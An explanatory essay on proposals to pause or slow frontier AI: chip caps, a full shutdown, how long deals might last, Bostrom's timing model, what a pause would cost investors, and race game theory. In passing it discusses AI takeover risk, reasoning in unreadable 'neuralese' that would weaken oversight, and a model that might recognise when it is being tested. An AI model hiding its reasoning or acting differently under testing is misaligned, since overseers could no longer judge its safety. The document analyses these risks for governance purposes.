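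Davidson also worries that Plan A brings China nearly level with the United States in chips and gives it every published method. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would have a much better chance of winning the race, which he thinks could end in a single global dictator. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship. It would be hard to remove the advantage to China without removing much of its reason to sign.

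### Freezing chips instead

Davidson proposes instead to ban new data centres and chip factories, and to raise AI's abilities slowly through better methods. If the deal failed, there would be far fewer spare chips to race with. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, a contributor to Plan A described a similar idea, "Plan A*", in which governments would let methods improve and rely on a tight supply of chips to slow that improvement. The contributor guessed that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds, and someone replied that it was one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

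The main drawback of limiting chips is that it could lead developers to build AI whose reasoning people can't read. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that write out their reasoning in words, but those with few chips would have to get more out of smaller models, perhaps by letting them reason in "neuralese", which consists of internal numbers. Davidson accepts that this is a serious drawback, but says researchers will have to learn to align such systems eventually.

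Methods also leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do. Davidson would reduce the leaks with better security and favour methods that work only at a very large scale or on licensed companies' special chips.

How long a cap on chips can last depends on how fast methods improve under it. The secret project in the Plan A scenario has about one two-hundredth of the compute that AI researchers worldwide had in 2029. Suppose that the full amount would have been just enough for superintelligence. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, the secret project catches up after

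ln 200 / ln *g* years.

At the two- to sixfold rate that Bengio and colleagues estimate, that would take three to eight years. If scarce chips halved the pace, so that each year's gain took two years, it would take 6 to 15. The estimate is rough and in some ways too pessimistic, since a commenter notes that most chips probably break after about five years of use, and methods that need enormous scale would not help a small project. Even so, 15 to 30 years looks optimistic unless inspectors find nearly every chip or progress in methods slows by much more than half.

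Ordinary devices are a smaller problem for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and personal computers, too many to use secretly. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same model would need about 1 percent or less after two years.

Davidson's best argument is that a cap on chips is easier to reverse than a build-up. If improving AI through better methods turns out to be too dangerous, governments can allow more chips and go back to improving AI by adding computing power. If they build the chips first and then find that the deterrent doesn't work, they have to demolish data centres that everyone has come to depend on.

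However, a discovery is even harder to reverse than a building, because no government could make researchers forget a way to build superintelligence on a few thousand chips if they found one. The reader who replied to Forethought worries about a similar possibility, a new kind of AI that keeps learning and needs far fewer examples. Freezing chips therefore seems better if methods improve in small steps, but dangerous if they improve in jumps. Davidson says he isn't sure which cap is safer and has the impression that the AI Futures Project isn't either.

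#### Could governments restrict ideas?

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks both caps miss the main danger, which is that researchers share what they discover. The commenter would make it a serious crime to spread advances in AI, and would allow only people with security clearances to study them. The commenter would also have the United States and China keep officials in each other's laboratories at all times.

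This might slow research a lot, because much AI progress has come from published work. But if the researchers then found a very efficient recipe for superintelligence, both governments would know it, and either could use it in secret. The deal would survive only if each government was too afraid of its own AI to try. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI was safe.

### Stopping all new training

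A shutdown avoids the choice between limiting chips and limiting methods. Soares also wants one because he thinks people who use AI to work on alignment are likely to arrive at wrong answers. In remarks Zvi quotes, he says the honest result of such research would probably be a warning to stop, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He nevertheless calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. An attempt at it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development, which he thinks could work.

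A shutdown could let people keep using existing AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that engineers could make a data centre extremely inefficient for training, for example by limiting the bandwidth between its chips, while still using it to answer customers' questions.

If chip factories kept running during a shutdown, though, they would still add to the stock of chips that could be used to advance AI quickly if the shutdown ended. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement therefore proposed dismantling the industry. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The commenter expected that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a failed deal.

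The reply was that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but secret projects would matter more. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage when chips are plentiful but could be decisive when hardly any others exist. By 2040 its owner might be a few years from automating AI research while official talks about how to restart dragged on.

The commenter thought it more than 70 percent likely that spies would discover such a project. Even if they didn't, its AI would have to build robots and factories before it could threaten anyone, and other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, robots and data centres would already exist, and a secret superintelligence could try to take them over. This is an advantage of a shutdown, unless a superintelligence could win without any industry.

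### How long would a deal last?

Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. His co-author Eli Lifland prefers Plan A to a shutdown mainly because he doubts that any deal will last. He gives a very uncertain estimate of roughly 35 to 40 percent for the chance that a deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years.

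If the yearly risk of failure is constant, a deal with a 60 to 65 percent chance of surviving five years has a yearly risk of about 8 to 10 percent. Its risk of failing is then 58 to 64 percent over ten years and more than 90 percent over thirty. Friedman reports a lower ten-year risk of 48 percent. That is consistent with the five-year estimate if deals get more stable with age, so that one which survives five years has only a 13 to 20 percent chance of failing in the next five. Lifland guesses that better AI would help to stabilise a deal, although he isn't confident.

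Lifland argues that if a deal failed after three years, people would have got much more done under Plan A than under a shutdown, because they would have used increasingly able AI to do a lot of alignment research and make better decisions.

The table uses invented numbers to compare the plans. In this example, alignment research takes 30 years without more capable AI, and working with expert-level AI adds a 2 percent risk of disaster each year. The last column is the chance that researchers finish before the deal fails or a disaster happens.

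| Plan | Years of research needed | Yearly risk that the deal fails | Yearly risk from the AI | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 30 | 9% | 0% | 6% |
| Plan A, if AI helps a lot | 10 | 9% | 2% | 32% |
| Plan A, if AI helps a little | 25 | 9% | 2% | 6% |
| Shutdown with a more durable deal | 30 | 3% | 0% | 40% |

If AI shortens the research to ten years, Plan A does about five times as well as a shutdown. If it saves only five years, the advantage disappears. A shutdown does best of all if something makes it last, such as the loss of the chip industry.

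Some people who replied to Lifland doubt that AI would save much time. One wrote that the things AI is good at, or soon will be, are not what limits alignment research, especially the exceptional work that might solve the problem. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 make it harder to believe that AI can do only routine research, although most safety research lacks the automatic checkers that mathematicians have.

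Others argued that a shutdown is simpler to judge. Its rule is roughly that nobody trains a new AI until almost everyone agrees that it's a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators have to keep deciding which models from dozens of companies are safe, and nobody has a reliable way to tell good safety arguments from bad ones. If regulators approved 100 models with a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake each time, they would have a 63 percent chance of making at least one. Lifland agrees that the first phase of a shutdown is harder to get wrong, and that Plan A has a higher risk of catastrophe from raising the cap too fast.

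A ban on new training is also easier to enforce than a moving limit, because inspectors only have to find out whether a large training run is taking place, not whether it uses a forbidden method. Governments may find it easier to agree on a ban than on a particular limit on ability, and once they allow some new training, there is no obvious place to stop.

This simplicity lasts only as long as the shutdown. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a commenter says that recent political momentum favours a shutdown more than Plan A. The reply is that a ban on all AI progress can't last for millennia, and the world would then face the same choice again. But few supporters need it to last that long. Lifland's preferred version stops progress for at least three to five years, then lets it resume much more slowly than under Plan A. He thinks a shutdown might be the better plan if deals were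 very durable, but that it should still aim for superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years because of the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects.

The plans also start more similarly than their names suggest. Both need inspectors and a reliable count of the world's chips, and Plan A begins with a temporary halt. Governments could therefore begin the same way under either plan and decide during the halt what to allow next. Whether to keep building chips would be the hardest decision to postpone, because each month of construction adds to the stock of chips that could later enable rapid AI progress.

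### Which cap suits which worry?

| Main worry | Cap it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A failed deal leads to a very fast intelligence explosion | Chips, or a shutdown that also stops chip production | There are fewer spare chips to race with. |
| Nobody would carry out the threat to destroy data centres | Chips, or a shutdown that also stops chip production | Less depends on the threat. |
| China would be too strong if the deal failed | Chips | The United States keeps its present lead, though China has less reason to sign. |
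| Better methods leak to secret projects | Methods | Hidden chips stay too few for longer. |
| People can't read how AI reasons | Methods | Large models can keep reasoning in words. |
| The deal fails within a few years | Methods, as in Plan A | More capable AI does useful research before then. |
| Regulators approve a dangerous model | All new training | Regulators have no new models to approve. |
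| AI leads alignment researchers to wrong answers | All new training | Researchers don't have to rely on more capable AI. |

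## What is lost by waiting?

If superintelligence could cure disease and stop ageing, each year of delay would lead to deaths it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how long people now alive should want to wait, given that a launch might kill them all. His answer was often a few years or less, which surprised many readers because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience.

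Daniel Kokotajlo compared even Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Bostrom finds that comparison misleading, because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home healthy. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide on a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will eventually kill them without it, so they can't wait forever for a better surgeon.

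### Launch now or never

Suppose people can either launch superintelligence now or give it up for good. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises the life expectancy of people now alive when

(1 − *x*) × (years expected with superintelligence) > (years expected without it),

or, rearranged,

*x* < 1 − (years without) / (years with).

Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left to live, roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, and so would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. The cut-off is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent.

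The arithmetic is correct, but few people would take the bet. A 3 percent chance of living another 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, only slightly more than people would otherwise have left. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he didn't mean that a 97 percent risk was acceptable, only that life expectancy rises up to that point. The 97 percent figure also assumes that superintelligence would end ageing. If it added just 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would drop to 33 percent.

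### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5 percent of people (1 in 40) die each year before the launch, while research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion *r* each year. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

0.97 / (1 − 40 ln(1 − *r*)).

If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, that threshold is 18.6 percent. At that level, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and each of them would lose an 81 percent chance of a very long life, so the gain and the loss are about equal. Research would take eight months to bring a starting risk of 20 percent down to the threshold.

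| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right corner. A LessWrong commenter who rebuilt the model found the error, and 31.4 is what the formula gives.)

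Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If research is fast, a short delay is enough. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that people do better to launch at once, unless the risk is enormous.

But the model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so 2.5 percent of people die in the first year. The actual figure is about 0.75 percent of the world's population, or 62 million deaths a year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Using that rate and leaving everything else unchanged, the best delay for a starting risk of 20 percent and a yearly cut of 10 percent rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer is somewhat lower because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it is much closer to 11 years than to eight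 months.

#### What people value

Bostrom then changes the assumption about what people want from their extra years. If the starting risk is 50 percent and research cuts it by 10 percent a year, the basic model gives a delay of 9.4 years.

Many people care less about the distant future than about the present. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5 percent as much as a year today. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 present years, compared with 18 for an ordinary life expectancy of 40 years. Discounting lowers the cut-off for the choice between now and never from 97 percent to 44 percent, but it raises the best delay only to 11.3 years.

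If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, people have more reason to hurry, and the best delay drops to 6.7 years. Finally, someone may value a tenth century of life less than the first. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot. For people with a moderate version of this preference, the best delay is 8.4 years. Though fairly cautious, they would still launch with a 21 percent chance of catastrophe.

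#### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research has made steady progress so far, but Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists. Until then, researchers have to guess what the dangerous system will be like. Afterwards, they can test the system itself in confinement and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again once they have made the easy discoveries.

In one of his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three and a half months after AGI becomes available, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. A starting risk of 50 percent falls to 26 percent after 1.3 years, but waiting another five years lowers it only to about 20 percent. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years.

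In Bostrom's example, AGI is five years away and research before then cuts the risk by only 5 percent a year. People would do best to skip those five years if they could, build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is 80 percent or more, the example gives no reason to hurry towards AGI, and the pause afterwards lengthens to between two and six years.

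Plan A is similar, with rapid progress to expert-level AI and then a halt of about five years, which is longer than most of Bostrom's pauses. Both plans depend on researchers learning a lot from a system that is nearly dangerous. Nobody has measured how much they would learn, and it could be much less if the model recognises when it is being tested.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a different model to show that a late pause isn't always best. Safety research can be more productive later, when AI is stronger, and later discoveries have less time to go out of date. But delaying the pause leaves people exposed to earlier dangers. In one example, a company with a 12-month lead uses all of it to pause and moves its research computing to safety, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. The company should pause late only if the gain in productivity outweighs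 the earlier risk.

#### Who can afford to wait

The best delay also differs from person to person. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or unhappy have less to lose from a launch. If governments give extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers recommend, they should launch sooner.

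Medical progress could reverse this. If people became confident that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, they would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. Bostrom thinks it might then be worth waiting the 50 years.

He doesn't claim that this settles what governments should do, since nobody can simply choose a launch date. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push research into the military, or gradually become permanent.

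### Objections

#### Only people now alive count

Philosophers call a view "person-affecting" if it counts what happens to existing people but not the loss of people who would otherwise have been born. Bostrom adopts such a view for the whole calculation, without saying it is correct. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, calls this a "deniability clause" in *Full speed ahead!*. He worries that Bostrom can disown the conclusion while politicians and AI companies act on it.

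Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the view "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers often examine such parts separately. He added that governments care much more about their present citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding human extinction as long as everyone alive today is happy.

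That difference changes the results a lot. The commenter who found the error in Bostrom's table also calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent. So even mostly selfish people should want a much longer delay than the one in Bostrom's basic model.

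#### Superintelligence may not end ageing for everyone

One commenter objected that the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary, and claimed that a million years would have made an immediate launch the best choice in almost every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the figure somewhat arbitrarily, but said the later models don't have this problem. Even in the basic model, the figure barely matters. If the starting risk is 50 percent and research cuts it by 10 percent a year, using a million years shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because the delay depends mainly on how fast people die and how fast research cuts the risk.

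A more serious difficulty is that Bostrom assumes everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. If only one survivor in ten does, and the rest live the 40 more years they would have had anyway, the average falls to 176 years. The highest risk of death at which launching now beats never launching then falls from 97 to 77 percent, and nine people in ten would be taking that risk for no gain in lifespan. Another commenter feared that a few powerful people would use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever, an outcome worse than death that the calculation leaves out.

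Others asked why Bostrom hadn't estimated the chance of defeating ageing without superintelligence. He models what would happen if death rates fell, but not how likely that is. Some suggested cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Bostrom replied that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks cryonics may already preserve people well enough, but almost nobody signs up for it, and research on ageing has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he considers another reason to pause late.

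#### Few people have agreed to the risk

A patient who chooses heart surgery risks only their own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

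Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar point on LessWrong. He said the analysis leaves the decision to a planner who ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision, and so can humanity. He also expects that the people who actually decide won't follow any ideal process, so it is useful to know which way to push them.

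This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question about who may impose the risk. Some commenters replied that a pause also imposes a risk on people without their consent, because a patient who dies waiting for a cure has lost as much as a victim of AI. Their opponents distinguished between killing people and failing to save them, as most legal systems do. Anyone who accepts that distinction should demand stronger evidence for a launch than for a delay.

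### If future generations count

Bostrom made the best-known case for putting safety before speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimates that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. If people eventually settle there, each second of delay prevents more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of their potential value, while extinction loses all of it. If the good future lasts a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of that time, or 10 million years of delay. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by as little as one part in 100 million.

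The 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it seems. *Astronomical Waste* already says that someone who cares mainly about existing people should emphasize speed more, since those people need advanced medicine before they die.

Even a person who values every future generation equally shouldn't wait forever, because something else might wipe out humanity first. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that danger against the danger of launching AI. Suppose again that the starting risk from AI is 20 percent and that research cuts it by 10 percent a year. If other causes have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, the best delay is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is then just under 1 percent. If that yearly chance is 1 percent, the best delay is about eight years. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational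 for humanity as a whole, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more.

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, denies that the argument of *Astronomical Waste* applies to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the planet without intelligent life, but AI systems that killed everyone would survive and might settle the galaxy themselves. In his view, human extinction caused by AI would be a terrible disaster for eight billion people but not an astronomical one.

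However, his argument requires an AI civilisation to be almost exactly as valuable as a human one. If it were 99 percent as valuable, replacing humanity would lose 1 percent of the future's value, and a one-percentage-point cut in the risk would be worth 100,000 years of delay instead of 10 million. Barnett's argument about prediction is better. He doubts that anyone can know whether a pause would improve the next billion years or just postpone the same outcome, because nobody can reliably foresee the effects of a housing policy even 30 years ahead.

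He therefore prefers to compare deaths among people now alive. By that measure, Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. A rough count supports both judgments. At the current rate, about 62 million people die in one year and 620 million in ten, while each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 83 million expected deaths. A one-year delay therefore saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the risk by about three-quarters of a point. That is a demanding standard for a long pause but not for a short one, at least for anyone who thinks the risk is anywhere near Paul Christiano's estimate of about 50 percent. Barnett thinks the risk is very low. He also thinks a pause would hardly reduce it, because engineers made aircraft and lifts safer mostly by learning from their use.

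### What a pause would cost investors

A pause would also cost money. Peter McCluskey, an investor worried about his own shares, estimated how much in *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). He imagines that an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028, so that spending on training falls by 90 percent and AI's abilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would.

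In his central estimate, the S&P 500 index of large American companies immediately falls by 27.8 percent, a little less than it fell at the start of the Covid pandemic, and loses about $20 trillion in value. After a year, the loss has shrunk to 17.6 percent.

| Part of the market | Immediate change | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | −69% | −64% |
| Chip makers | −56% | −50% |
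| Companies that sell AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Large cloud companies | −34% | −24% |
| Companies outside AI | −12% | −1% |

The length of the pause makes little difference. A one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5 percent, and a four-year pause lowers it by 29.6 percent. This is probably because McCluskey expects regulation to continue after the pause and hold AI to half its unregulated rate of progress, so investors lose much of the expected growth either way. In his model, the fastest-growing part of the AI industry takes in $26 trillion a year by 2040 with a pause and $201 trillion without one. The larger figure exceeds what the whole world economy produces today.

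These figures depend on his assumption that by 2028 investors will expect AI to push economic growth to 30 percent a year by 2040. The index falls by only 19 percent if AI matters less to the economy and companies can earn more from existing models, and by 36 percent if AI matters more and companies can earn less from them.

$20 trillion is not a large sum compared with any serious risk of extinction. It comes to about $2,400 for each person alive. If a pause lowered the risk by one percentage point, it would cost about $240,000 for each expected life saved, while American regulators routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved. Falling share prices aren't the only harm from a pause, since people would also wait longer for new medicines and cheaper goods. But part of the fall is temporary panic. McCluskey himself says he will probably support a pause by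 the time one is politically possible.

The losses matter more for whether a pause can happen, because they would fall mainly on a few rich companies and their shareholders, who would have good reason to lobby against it. McCluskey expects medium-sized political pressure to weaken a pause, but strong pressure for one from voters if AI is taking their jobs. A reader of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* on LessWrong thought he still underestimated the pressure from voters, because if office workers in most industries were losing their jobs, many voters might care more about those jobs than about the stock market.

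## Could governments and companies hold AI back?

Public opposition has slowed valuable technologies before. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists about ten fields in which worries about safety or ethics kept progress far below what was possible, including nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food. At the time, many people who feared extinction from AI had spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence but dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious to discuss.

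She also thinks commercial forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because nobody in 1930 knew what penicillin would be worth, whereas investors have already bet enormous sums on AI.

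### What happened to earlier limits

| Precedent | What people restrained | How long it lasted | Why it held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another | About seven months from July 1974, then graded safety rules | It held because few laboratories did this work, most relied on public money, and they expected to resume soon. |
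| Human cloning | Attempts to produce a cloned child | Since 1997, with no confirmed birth | It has held because most people find the idea repugnant, demand is small, and most attempts in animals fail. |
| Nuclear power | New reactors, mainly in Western countries | American regulators authorised none from 1979 to 2011 | Accidents, rising costs and cheap coal and gas held it back in some countries. France and China kept building. |
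| New START | Long-range nuclear warheads, to 1,550 deployed on each side | 2011 until Russia suspended it in 2023 | It held while each side could check the other and had more than enough weapons. It failed over the war in Ukraine. |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's enrichment of uranium | January 2016 to May 2018 | A new American president withdrew, although inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying. |

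AI researchers who call for a slowdown most resemble the biologists who called for a halt to some of their own field's research in 1974. Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, and scientists did. Scientists then met at Asilomar in California to work out which experiments could resume and with what precautions. This shows that experts can agree quickly on a short halt, but not that they could sustain one for ten years. The biologists also faced no pressure from shareholders expecting a return.

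The limit on human cloning is the only one in the table that has held worldwide for decades, and it has held without a treaty between the great powers. Grace points out that China imprisoned a scientist there who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. Countries with very different cultures arrived at similar rules, which is some evidence that they could do the same for AI. But a cloned genius would take twenty years to grow up, while a better AI model is useful to a company or an army as soon as it is ready.

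Large data centres, like nuclear power stations, are expensive, easy to find and dependent on the electricity grid, so a hostile public has many chances to obstruct them. Grace argues that regulators don't need to understand a technology well to slow it down, because there are many more ways to make something work badly than to make it work. That is probably true, but clumsy rules also hold back things people need. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

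Limits on nuclear power also stayed national. Germany could close its last reactors in 2023 without worrying that France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, would come to dominate it. A country that stopped developing AI while others continued would worry about being dominated by them.

The two arms deals come closest to what an AI agreement would need, because the parties distrusted each other and relied on inspectors. An AI agreement would be harder than New START in one way, because the same chips can do more each year as methods improve, while a warhead was no more destructive in 2020 than in 2011.

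Russia left one of the arms deals during a war, and the United States left the other after an election. Neither deal ended because an inspector caught somebody cheating. Plan A's inspections would make cheating harder, but they wouldn't prevent either kind of withdrawal. Eli Lifland's guess that an AI deal has a 35 to 40 percent chance of failing within five years looks reasonable given this record, though two treaties are a very small sample.

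### The race argument

The most common objection to a slowdown is that whoever slows down alone loses. Grace models this as a game between two players, A and B, who could be countries or companies. Each player chooses to build powerful AI or hold back. A player who builds loses one unit, but a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Each cell of the table gives A's result first and B's second.

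| Ordinary race | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, +9 |
| **A builds** | +9, −10 | −1, −1 |

A does better by building, whether or not B builds, and the same is true for B. So both build and each loses one unit, which neither would have lost if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

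Grace objects that this game leaves out the danger of AI itself. Suppose that if anybody builds it, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone loses ten units. The expected results are then as follows.

| Race with a 50% risk of disaster | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now A should do whatever B does. If B holds back, A is worse off building. If B builds, A gains little by holding back, because the disaster may happen anyway, and if it doesn't, B takes everything.

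The result depends on the risk, *p*. If the other player holds back, a player can expect 9 − 20*p* from building, which is better than holding back only if *p* is below 45 percent. If the other player builds, a player gets −1 − 10*p* by building too and −10 by holding back, so building is better until *p* reaches 90 percent. Both players therefore build when *p* is below 45 percent and hold back when it is above 90 percent. Between those values, each does best by doing the same as the other.

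In these numbers, extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times as bad, building alone has a payoff of 9 − 110*p*, which makes it a mistake once the risk exceeds about 8 percent. The 90 percent threshold stays the same, because a player who holds back while the other builds is exposed to the disaster anyway. So at most of the risk levels that experts give, either restraint or a race can last, depending on whether the two sides trust each other.

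How much A must trust B before holding back also depends on how bad extinction is compared with losing. At a 50 percent risk and with Grace's original numbers, A should build if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that B is building. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, that threshold rises to 92 percent.

Unfortunately, the outcome depends on how large each player believes the risk is. If B thinks the risk is 2 percent, B builds, and A then does better by building too, even though A thinks the risk is 50 percent. The least worried player can therefore push everyone else into a race. Persuading that player may do more good than an agreement among those who already want to slow down.

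Grace also tried a more complicated model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. The other player is still better off putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because half of that safety work also protects the rival's AI. She says her models probably aren't very good, and this result depends on the rival using the research. But they do show that having a rival who is racing doesn't automatically mean a player should race too. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she adds that the AI itself might win an AI race.

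### Would fear at home outweigh rivalry?

Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised Plan A, doubts that governments are bound to race. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble in both the United States and China well before superintelligence, and he expects leaders who fear for their own position to become cautious.

Ngo expects the conflict in the United States to be between the parties. Republicans remember a decade of censorship on social media and fear the same from AI, while Democrats worry about the power of technology bosses such as Elon Musk. In China, the Communist Party would worry mainly about keeping control over the population. Ngo accepts that AI could strengthen that control through surveillance. But it could also give people new ways to express discontent, and he thinks Chinese leaders care more about stability than American leaders do.

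As historical evidence, he argues that even at the height of the Cold War, the United States could have competed much harder with the Soviet Union but was busy with domestic quarrels over civil rights and Vietnam. A reader asked whether Vietnam was really a domestic issue. Vietnam is an awkward example, since the American government fought that war largely because of its rivalry with communist powers.

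Ngo also argues that talk of a race helps to cause one. He compares people who treat an American–Chinese race as inevitable to John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, who favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces. Von Neumann's logic seemed rigorous, but the two countries avoided the war he thought rational. Grace's second table shows how such talk could do harm. If A's estimate of the chance that B is building rises from 10 to 30 percent, A should start building, even if B had no plans to.

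Grace points out that if fear of China is all that stops America from regulating AI, then China is in a very good position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both countries slow down.

Ngo doesn't predict that the two countries will avoid a race. He also excludes American AI companies, among which he thinks the prophecy of a race has already fulfilled itself. Instead of becoming cautious about developing AI, a frightened government might take over the companies and continue in secret, or decide that it needs better AI to watch its own citizens.

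His practical advice is stronger than his forecast. He thinks an international deal would last longer if it grew out of laws each country already had, and the Iran agreement supports this view. The US Senate never ratified that agreement as a treaty, so a later president could abandon it.

### What people asked for in 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement organised with two non-profits, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

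The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, and no signatory promised to change the present pace.

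By September some of the same people were asking for more. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing "at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei said that companies must improve their models more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast".

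Amodei argued that AI companies needed to pace themselves because AI had begun to help build its own successors and because of the Hugging Face hack, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace themselves.

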